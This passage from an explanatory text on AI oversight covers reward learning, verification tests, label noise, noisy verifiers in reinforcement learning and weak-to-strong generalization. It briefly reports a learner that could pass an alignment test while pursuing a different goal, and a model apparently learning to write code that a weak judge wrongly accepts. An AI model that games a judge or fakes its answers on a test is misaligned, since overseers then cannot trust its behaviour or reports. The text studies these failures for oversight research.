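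R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x).

Here φᵢ(x) is the amount of feature i in outcome x, such as hours of sunshine, and wᵢ is how much the overseer cares about it. If both sides know the features, the target is the list of weights, w. A feature can be a complicated function of the outcome, so this form is less restrictive than it looks.

### Cutting the space of weights

Every possible list of weights is a point in a space with k dimensions. If the traveller prefers holiday A to holiday B, then

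w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The weights that satisfy this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary, in what mathematicians call a half-space. For instance, if A has two more hours of sunshine a day than B but takes three hours longer to reach, a traveller who picks A rules out all weights that make three hours of travel too high a price for two hours of sunshine.

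A demonstration, in which the overseer does the task itself, can produce many half-spaces at once. If the overseer takes action a in situation s, a learner that trusts the choice can infer that a is at least as good as every alternative b:

w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s,a) gives the expected amount of each feature after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with later amounts counting for less. A traveller who books one of a thousand hotels produces 999 half-spaces, one for each hotel rejected. But if someone else drew up the list of hotels, the booking conveys at most ten bits, because it has only 1,000 possible results. Most of the 999 half-spaces rule out little that the others don't already rule out.

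Suppose a holiday has 100 features, and each is worth a whole number of pounds to the traveller, from £1 to £1,000. There are 1,000¹⁰⁰ possible lists of weights, and specifying one takes about 997 bits, so the planner needs at least 997 comparisons. It can come close to this by asking about one feature at a time, starting with "Would you pay £500 for a balcony?" Ten questions that each halve the range are enough to find the value of one feature, so 1,000 are enough for all of them.

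A questionnaire fixed in advance has to be far longer. In 100 dimensions, m flat boundaries create at most Σ C(m,i) regions, summed over i from 0 to 100, and this total does not reach 1,000¹⁰⁰ until m is about 38,000. Each region corresponds to one pattern of answers, so with a shorter questionnaire, some different lists of weights must produce the same answers.

### Choosing demonstrations

An overseer who knows the reward weights can choose demonstrations that quickly rule out incorrect weights. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) studied how to find the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The learner only needs weights that lead it to act as well as the overseer, which may differ from the overseer's exact weights.

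Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. One of Brown and Niekum's examples is a grid of six cells, one of them grey, with an exit in the top left corner. If the demonstrated route would have missed the grey cell anyway, the learner can't rule out that grey and white cells are equally bad. If the route starts in the top right corner and detours around the grey cell, the learner can infer everything it needs to know.

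Their algorithm first computes the best policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) and lists the half-spaces it implies, discarding any that the others make redundant. Next it generates a demonstration from each possible starting point and records which half-spaces each one establishes. Finally, it selects demonstrations using the same greedy set-cover method as for labelled examples, each time picking the one that establishes the most half-spaces still missing.

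Brown and Niekum give the algorithm an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the demonstrations contain no errors. For greedy methods of this kind, that figure normally means that a set of greedily chosen demonstrations establishes at least 63% as many half-spaces as the best set of the same size. The usual guarantee for establishing all the half-spaces is weaker. With 100 half-spaces, the greedy method may need up to about five times the minimum number of demonstrations.

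The algorithm did well when Brown and Niekum compared it with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes. The earlier method estimates the volume of the remaining weights and stops when it can't shrink that volume further. If the overseer demonstrates two equally good actions in the same situation, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the earlier method stops even if many wrong weights are left. The table gives averages over 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features.

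| Method | Actions demonstrated | Situations where the learner then acts wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, with 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The chosen demonstrations also serve as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, asking where the learner's current policy risked the largest loss came close to the benchmark. Asking where the learner was most unsure what to do ended up no better than asking at random.

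A learner can benefit from knowing that the overseer chose the demonstrations to be informative. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, one learner looked for weights under which the demonstrations would be both correct and informative, and so treated what the overseer left out as evidence. It learned faster than a learner that only required the demonstrations to be correct.

The first step is the difficult one for a weak overseer because it requires the best policy. Someone who plays chess badly cannot demonstrate good play, but may still be able to say which of two final positions they prefer.

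### When the learner lacks a feature

Demonstrations can mislead a learner that does not perceive the features the overseer cares about. For example, a travel planner may have every ferry timetable but no feature for how remote a place feels. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell.

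The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that copies only what it can perceive might instead alternate at the left-hand end, where it would visit the middle just as rarely but lose 0.75 per step. An overseer who wants to avoid the worst outcome would do better to demonstrate alternating between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. This policy earns less, but the learner then either gains or loses only 0.25 per step.

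Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk. Scale the true weights w so that their squares add up to 1. The teaching risk ρ is the largest value of w · v over all changes v in the features that have length at most 1 and that the learner cannot perceive. If the learner perfectly copies the overseer's behaviour as far as it can perceive it, then

difference in true reward ≤ ρ × (size of the difference in total features).

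Imperfect copying adds another term. In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, its maximum, because the one cell the learner recognises has zero weight.

The remedy is to teach the missing features, for example by adding a sensor to a robot or explaining a concept. Haug and colleagues propose always teaching the available feature that reduces the risk most. In their experiments, this worked much better than teaching features at random and nearly as well as simulating the learner to find the most useful feature. The bound is pessimistic, since teaching the learner to recognise the right-hand end cell lowers ρ only to 0.77 but already rules out the mirror-image policy. The overseer also has to know which features the learner lacks, which may be hard to find out when the learner is more capable.

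### Testing instead of teaching

A learner may already have the right weights, from its reading or from earlier training, and the overseer may only need to confirm this. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a check to a driving test. The question is whether everything the learner might do is optimal under the overseer's reward function. The learner passes if its own weights w′ satisfy

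w′ · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0

for every optimal action a and every worse action b. The inequality is strict because a learner whose weights were all zero would be indifferent between all actions, and so could do anything.

The number of questions depends on what the learner can report. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of situations that can follow from one action.

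| What the learner reports | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| All its weights | 1 |
| The reward in a chosen situation | at most k |
| The long-run value of a situation or action | at most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | enough to exclude all unacceptable weights |
| What it would do in a chosen situation | no number gives certainty |

These counts don't measure information in bits, since a single answer that lists 100 weights, each with 1,000 possible values, contains about as much information as 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Counting preferences comes closer to counting bits, and a few preferences can be enough for verification. In one example, a robot on an island gains 50 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each step on land and 50 for each step into water. Two comparisons verify any robot that meets the test's assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers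 the exit to wandering about, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

Checking a reward function can take fewer questions than conveying it, because the tester already knows which questions would expose an error. The two prices that teach a limit of £180 are also enough to check it, whereas a planner asking its own questions needed ten. Brown and colleagues explain that a teacher supplies examples with their answers, while a tester supplies the examples and asks for the answers. When the questions are about single cases, the shortest exact test is therefore the smallest teaching set. Checking twenty independent either-or preferences takes as many questions as conveying them, since each one needs its own question.

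For the 100 features priced in whole pounds, checking the planner's prices takes 101 comparisons, whereas conveying the prices takes about 1,000. The traveller first asks, for each feature, whether the planner values it above a threshold 50p below its true price. The traveller then asks whether the planner's prices add up to less than 50p above the true total. If every answer is yes, no price is too low, and none can be too high without making the total too high. The check is shorter because it only confirms prices the planner already has, so a planner that fails still has to learn them.

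This assumes that overseers can state their own weights, which most people cannot. Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons in a simulated driving task. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every learner correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 comparisons that person had made. A pilot with real human answers reached 72% accuracy. The overseer has to do most of the work before the test exists, but can then reuse it on any number of learners.

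The exact tests also assume that the learner is rational, meaning that it always chooses what is best according to some reward function, and that this function uses the same features as the overseer's. Rationality is a strong assumption, but it allows a few answers to predict behaviour in situations the test doesn't cover. A learner with inconsistent habits could pass the test and then behave badly elsewhere, and so could one that gives the expected answers while pursuing a different goal. Observing the learner's actions avoids relying on its reports, but a learner that acts correctly once may not do so again.

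Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify a rational learner with two questions, to within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same situations and reward function. Learning an unknown reward function takes more questions of a similar kind, and their number grows with the logarithm of the number of situations. But the tester must be able to construct any environment, and each answer must be a complete policy, with an action for every situation.

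### Different rewards, same behaviour

Certain kinds of feedback cannot reveal some differences between reward functions, however much feedback the overseer provides. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions each kind leaves indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

The best-known case is potential shaping. Give each situation s any number Φ(s), and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

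R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. The bonus for entering a situation cancels against the charge for leaving it. Over a whole plan only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every plan from that starting point. No demonstration can therefore reveal Φ, and a learner that only wants the best plan does not need to know it.

The ambiguity becomes harmful when circumstances change. Suppose a ferry sails half the time, and a traveller's behaviour shows that heading for the harbour is worth 10 to them on average. They may value a sailing at 20 and a cancellation at 0, or the reverse. Both valuations fit everything they do. If the ferry starts sailing nine times out of ten, the trip to the harbour is worth 18 under the first valuation and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the probabilities have changed,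 a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give actions any value.

Demonstrations under different conditions reduce this ambiguity, because a traveller who dislikes sailing will behave differently from one who dislikes cancellations when ferries become reliable. The planner can also ask the traveller to compare a sailing directly with a cancellation. Combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out reward functions that the other does not.

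### Preferences and mistakes

The half-space method assumes that the overseer chooses well. If the overseer sometimes errs, the learner has to work out both what the overseer wants and what mistakes the overseer makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The learner observes only that behaviour, p(R), and any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable p. For example, a traveller who misses the ferry may have wanted to sail and misread the timetable, or may have wanted to stay and missed it on purpose.

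Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. Someone who pursues R in the ordinary human way behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, −R, and is wrong in the opposite way. A few extra instructions turn a program for one into a program for the other. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they did and never makes a mistake.

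To remove the ambiguity, a learner needs an assumption about how people's wants relate to their behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. If the learner assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, it can rule out the reversed reward function. It still can't rule out the explanation that every action was intended, so it also needs some idea of what a mistake looks like. A common assumption is that people make random errors, and make fewer when more is at stake, but a learner that assumes this will misread systematic biases. The traveller could say "I misread the timetable", but this helps only if the learner assumes that such statements are usually true.

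This result is less discouraging than it seems, because people must already share assumptions of this kind. Every day they judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and they often agree. A learner might learn these assumptions from people's writing, but it would still need a reason to adopt them.

### How strongly people prefer something

Error-free comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order. If a traveller ranks the beach above the city and the city above the mountains, the learner still can't tell whether they would choose the city for certain over a coin toss between the beach and the mountains. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the reward function up to its scale and potential shaping. Errors can also reveal how strong the preferences are, if the learner knows how the error rate depends on the difference in reward between the options.

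Even without gambles, knowing the order of an overseer's preferences is not enough. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two AI models, each of which gives the better answer to one of two questions. Comparing the answers to each question shows which is better but not which question matters more, so it cannot determine which model the overseer would prefer. The paper proposes asking how much the overseer would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. This measures the difference in reward directly, provided each pound is worth the same to the overseer however many they have.

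The loss can be larger when many people supply the comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value for the population to the average value the method achieves. They assume that a person picks the option worth u more to them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βu)), where every value lies between 0 and 1 and β measures how reliably people choose.

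Suppose people choose correctly 99% of the time when one option is worth 1 to them and the other nothing, so that β is about 4.6. A quiet retreat is worth 1 to 18.7% of travellers and nothing to the rest. Several resorts are each worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority. Because that difference in value is small, members of the majority choose a resort over the retreat only 61% of the time. The retreat and the resorts therefore each win half of their comparisons, so the comparisons give no way to tell them apart, even though the retreat's average value is 0.187 and a resort's is 0.081.

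In the worst case of this kind, the distortion is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 here. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee less when there are many options. A method called Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, achieves this minimum. The Bradley–Terry method, which scores answers as if everyone shared the same preferences, does worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β if the trained model also has to stay close to the original one.

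Slightly richer feedback can remove the ambiguity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, if the preferences have a suitable structure. Asking for the best of three options can also work. In the example, people who reject one resort for the retreat would tend to reject the next one too, and these linked choices would reveal the minority.

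### What the overseer cannot see

An overseer's feedback reflects what they believe happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner model those beliefs. In their account, an outcome's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the overseer's weight for it. The overseer scores the outcome using the same weights, but applies them to the features they believe are present. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes to the weights that would leave every score the same but alter the true value of some outcome.

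In one of their examples, a person scores four pieces of code on security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a security flaw that the person misses. Because the person believes that none of the four has a security flaw, the scores are consistent with any weight on security flaws, and a learner could conclude that such flaws are good.

Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw the person does notice resolves this. Suppose the person gives 4 points to code they believe is valid and has no other notable feature, and −6 to valid code with a visible security flaw. The weight on a security flaw is then −10. The learner can work out that the code with the hidden flaw deserves −6, although the person gave it 4.

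To do this, the learner must be able to detect the flaw itself and must know that the person missed it. If it wrongly believes that the person saw the flaw, it will treat the 4 points as approval. A stronger learner may well be able to detect the flaw, but to know what the person missed, it needs an accurate model of what the person notices. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. They prove that the model need not match the person's beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model could, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Their work is theoretical, so experiments are needed to test whether an AI model's representations meet these conditions.

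## Random and systematic errors in labels

A reviewer who has never heard of a certain security flaw will miss it in every piece of code. A reviewer who sometimes presses the wrong button also gives wrong labels, but nothing about the code predicts which labels will be wrong. Collecting more labels makes up for these accidental errors, but not for the errors caused by a reviewer's missing knowledge.

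### What a random error costs

Suppose each yes-or-no answer reaches the learner reversed with probability η, the noise rate, whatever the case and whatever happened to earlier answers. Write X for the right answer and Y for the one the learner receives. As for any channel,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For someone who knows X, the only uncertainty about Y is whether a reversal occurred, so H(Y|X) is h(η), the binary entropy function. H(Y) is at most one bit, which it reaches when yes and no are equally likely. The capacity is therefore

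C = 1 − h(η).

An overseer who is wrong a quarter of the time conveys at most 0.19 bits per answer, and one who is wrong 40% of the time conveys at most 0.03. The capacity is zero at an error rate of η = 1/2 and rises again above that, because a learner that knew its overseer was usually wrong could reverse every answer.

Near η = 1/2, the capacity is roughly 0.72(1 − 2η)². Raising the noise rate from 0.4 to 0.45 halves the overseer's advantage over a coin toss, which cuts the capacity to a quarter.

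### Enough labels to find the rule

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, calculated how many randomly chosen cases are enough to learn a rule from labels with random errors. If every label is right, the learner can discard any rule that conflicts with a label. With N candidate rules, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) labels are then enough to eliminate every rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2²⁰ rules, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 169 labels. If some labels are wrong, this method may discard the right rule, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that conflicts with the fewest labels.

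The right rule conflicts only with wrong labels, so its conflict rate is η. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of cases conflicts with the correct labels on those cases and the wrong labels on the others, which gives a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The right rule therefore has the lowest expected rate whenever η is below 1/2. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases trails it by at least ε(1 − 2η). To tell them apart, the learner has to measure each rate to within half that gap, and

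m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough. The table uses the same N, ε and δ as before.

| Noise rate | Bits per label, at most | Labels per bit, at least | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,510 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 5,480 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 14,000 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 34 | 87,800 |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 138 | 351,000 |

Near η = 1/2 the last two columns grow at the same pace, because both depend on 1/(1 − 2η)².

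The formula overestimates the number of labels needed at zero noise, giving 3,510 when 169 would be enough. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), about d/ε labels are enough when errors are random, where d is the VC dimension, compared with d/ε² when the errors can take any form. The noise factor is harder to improve. For a noise rate of 1/2 − Δ, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a sufficient number of labels of order d/(εΔ²), which has the same squared noise factor.

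Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, derived a lower bound on the number of labels by dividing the bits a learner needs by the bits each label carries. If any two of the 2²⁰ rules differ on more than a fifth of cases, then by Fano's inequality a learner needs 18.7 bits for a 95% chance of success. That takes at least 100 labels at a noise rate of 0.25 and about 640 at 0.4.

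Independent errors therefore slow teaching but don't change what the learner eventually learns. The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate beforehand. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with 1/4 as a trial upper bound on the rate and checks whether some rule conflicts with clearly less than 1/4 of the labels. If none does, it collects more labels and tries 3/8, then 7/16, and so on. This works because the lowest conflict rate of any rule is the noise rate.

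Finding the best-fitting rule can still be computationally hard. Angluin and Laird prove that it is NP-complete for rules like the lender's, which require certain conditions from a list. They also give an efficient way to learn such rules by checking each condition separately. If the lender requires a condition, every recorded approval of an applicant who lacks it is an error, so with 10% noise the recorded approval rate among these applicants is 10%. If the condition is optional and 30% of the applicants who lack it still qualify, the recorded rate is 34%.

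### When errors follow the case

The correct rule is guaranteed to fit the labels best only if the noise rate is below 1/2 for every case. An average below 1/2 is not enough. Angluin and Laird give an example with two cases whose correct label is yes. The rarer case makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the common one is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore conflicts with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that labels the rarer case no conflicts with only 47.2%.

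The same thing can happen with far fewer errors. If the overseer always labels the common case correctly, only 6% of all labels are wrong. The correct rule conflicts with that 6%, but the wrong rule conflicts with only 4%, so a learner that picks the best-fitting rule gets the rarer case wrong every time. Its error rate is 10%, compared with the overseer's 6%, and more labels make it more likely to choose the wrong rule.

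A learner can eventually overcome errors that vary from case to case if the error rate stays below 1/2 everywhere. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that a learner that picks the best-fitting rule needs no more labels under malicious label noise than under random errors. An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt does more harm. Diochnos gives an example in which corrupting a fairly modest number of examples leads such a learner to a catastrophically bad rule.

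An adversary that can invent whole examples imposes a minimum error rate on every learner. Kearns and Li prove this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* by constructing two targets for which the adversary can make the data identical. For example, a mail filter might have to learn which of two kinds of mail, invoices or prize offers, is fraudulent while an adversary controls a tenth of the examples.

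| Label | Undisputed messages | Invoices | Prize offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 80 | 10 | 10 |

If invoices are fraudulent, the adversary has added the ten prize offers labelled as fraud and the ten invoices labelled as legitimate. If prize offers are fraudulent, it has added the other twenty. The learner sees the same table either way and can only guess. A wrong guess misclassifies 10 of every 90 real frauds and 10 of every 90 legitimate messages, or 11% of each.

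Kearns and Li show that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the fraction of malicious examples is below ε/(1 + ε). *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the learner's error in such models, whereas random errors allow any accuracy short of perfection. With enough examples, however, the best-fitting rule has an error rate below ε if the fraction of malicious examples is below ε/4, so 2.5% malicious examples need not cause more than 10% errors.

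Random errors can set a similar floor when the overseer sends only positive examples. Kearns and Li prove that the limit of ε/(1 + ε) then applies to almost any class of rules if the learner doesn't know the exact noise rate. For example, a planner that sees only a traveller's approved holidays cannot tell whether a holiday that rarely appears is one the traveller likes or one approved by mistake. Rejections would help, because a holiday the traveller dislikes would appear among them repeatedly.

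### A mistake or a different goal

Anna wants a quiet hotel and wrongly believes that hotels by the harbour are quiet. Ben likes quiet hotels too, but he also enjoys harbour noise, so he and Anna give the planner the same labels.

| Hotel | Label from Anna and from Ben | Suits Anna | Suits Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, in a village | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy, in the city centre | No | No | No |
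| Noisy, by the harbour | Yes | No | Yes |

If the planner doesn't know which of the two it is serving, a million such labels carry no information about whether the traveller welcomes noise by the harbour. Measuring the noise would not settle the question either, since the planner can already tell that the hotels are noisy, and both travellers approve of them. The planner could instead ask, "Would you accept a harbour hotel if it turned out to be noisy?" Anna would say no and Ben would say yes. This question distinguishes them because the answer no longer depends on Anna's false belief.

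Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If 21 reviewers are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.1% of cases. If half of each reviewer's errors instead come from a misconception they all share, the majority is wrong on 10% of cases, and adding more reviewers with the same misconception will not reduce that.

### Agreement between raters

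An organisation that collects comparisons may have no way to check them against the truth, but it can measure how often two raters agree. If each is wrong independently with probability η, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = (1 − η)² + η².

It follows that (1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1, so the factor in Angluin and Laird's formula is 1/(2a − 1). The agreement rate also determines the maximum number of bits each comparison can carry.

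| Agreement rate | Implied noise rate | Bits per comparison, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 18% | 0.31 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.70 |

At 70% agreement, for example, 1,000 comparisons carry at most about 310 bits.

Shared mistakes make these figures too optimistic. Any two of the 21 reviewers agree on 68% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 82% if they share the misconception. The formula would then give a noise rate of 10%, although each reviewer is still wrong 20% of the time. Differences in taste have the opposite effect, because the formula would count two travellers' disagreement about beaches as error even if both were reporting their own wishes perfectly.

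### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

Two studies from 2026 tested how wrong verdicts affect language models learning to write Python programs. Both used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict the outcome from a single number, J, which is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For random errors at rate η, J is 1 − 2η, the quantity that Angluin and Laird square. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer falls at a speed proportional to

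J p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. They take over if J is negative, and at J = 0 there is no systematic change. Noise with a positive J would thus affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps and tested it on 594 others. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. Each result is an average of five runs.

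| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of sign occurs where the theory predicts. At J = −0.1, each verdict at the start of training carried only about 0.003 bits of information about whether an answer was right, yet the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the collapse may have gone further than J alone implies partly because answers that ran past the length limit always got a reward of zero, which could lower J as the model got worse.

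Two of the settings have the same J, 0.3, but gave different results. At the start of training, when most of the model's answers are wrong, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer conveys about 0.12 bits per verdict, while one that never rejects a right answer conveys about 0.06. This difference may explain why accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones.

After 1,410 steps, the models with J = 0.3 were still five or six points behind those trained on clean labels. Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have closed the gap, so the experiment doesn't establish that noisy and clean training reach the same end point.

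In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. The score is the average share of tests that the model's programs pass, with a penalty for answers that contain no code block. The untrained model averaged 0.487 over three runs. In the main experiment, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem. The table gives the average of two evaluations late in training.

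| Chance of reversal | Runs | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 |

Noise of up to 30% lowered the model's score by about two points or less, although the 95% confidence intervals allow losses of around four. These errors were the least harmful kind because they were redrawn each time the model was given a problem, so there was no persistent mistake for it to learn.

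Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations. The best score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.781 with both at 50%. Nearly all the combinations were run only once, and every run used the same random seed. Whenever only one type of error occurred in a group of attempts, every attempt received the same verdict, so the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore had almost no effect, and the results can't show which type of error does more harm.

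The score of 0.781 with both error rates at 50% is compatible with the gain of only 0.6 points that Rad and colleagues found there, because the model of Plesner and colleagues had another source of information. The penalty for a missing code block was never subject to noise, and the untrained model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so it could raise its score simply by learning to finish. Picking the best score from a fluctuating run also inflates the result. In the main experiment, the best scores at 50% averaged 0.599, but the late scores averaged 0.355, below the untrained model, and varied widely between runs.

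Reversing a whole group also destroys less information than reversing each result separately. Even if half the groups were reversed, the learner could still see which attempts in a group got the same result. It would lack only the one bit needed to tell which were right, like the planner that did not know what a nod meant. GRPO cannot use this information, because a reversed group pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups were reversed and 0.852 when test results were reversed separately, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

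Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Such a judge may make the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of program. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. One would expect this later decline alongside rising judge scores if the model was learning to write programs that the judge wrongly accepted, but the evidence is weak because there was only one run per judge.

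## When the learner outperforms its weaker teacher

A learner can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. If the labels contain only random errors, the rule that fits them best is still the right one. But a weaker AI model makes systematic errors, giving the same wrong answer each time it gets the same question, and a stronger model trained on its labels could learn to copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the stronger model copies only some of these errors and usually becomes more accurate than its teacher.

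### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model, called the teacher, in place of the human overseer, and a large one, called the student, as the learner. They trained the teacher on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained the student on those labels alone, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling, which is how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

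They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student would reach 90% with correct labels, and it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, the gap recovered is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the 90% ceiling scores 1.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

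| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

The last task comes closest to conveying what people want, and it had the worst results.

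Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures. On the language tasks, they added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped in chess, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

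### Where the extra accuracy comes from

By the data-processing inequality, training cannot add to the information that the labels contain about the task. The student does better than its labels because pre-training gives it a second source of information.

Suppose the student has learned 1,024 concepts from its reading and can apply each without mistakes. One of them is whether a review is favourable. If the student considers all of them equally likely to be what the teacher means, it needs ten bits of information to identify the right one. Labels that are wrong 30% of the time carry at most 0.12 bits each, so about 85 of them could be enough in principle. The student would then judge every review correctly, because it needed the labels only to identify a concept it could already apply.

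*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the effect to complementary knowledge. Its example is a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of questions, so 75% is well within their combined knowledge.

This works only if the teacher's mistakes don't follow a pattern the student can easily learn. With unlimited data, a student that can imitate its teacher perfectly will do so and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the fraction of the gap recovered by about 0.05 on the preference task and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that point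 requires correct labels. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did.

### Errors that the student filters out

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student gains when it predicts a number and its error is the mean squared difference. Their student has a fixed set of features from pre-training and learns only how to weight them.

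Suppose a teacher that scores hotels has two unrelated biases. It underrates hotels with long names, which adds 4 to its mean squared error, and overrates hotels near the beach, which adds 1. The student has a feature for distance from the beach but none that tracks name length, so it learns the beach bias but cannot reproduce the name bias. Its mean squared error is therefore 1, compared with 5 for the teacher.

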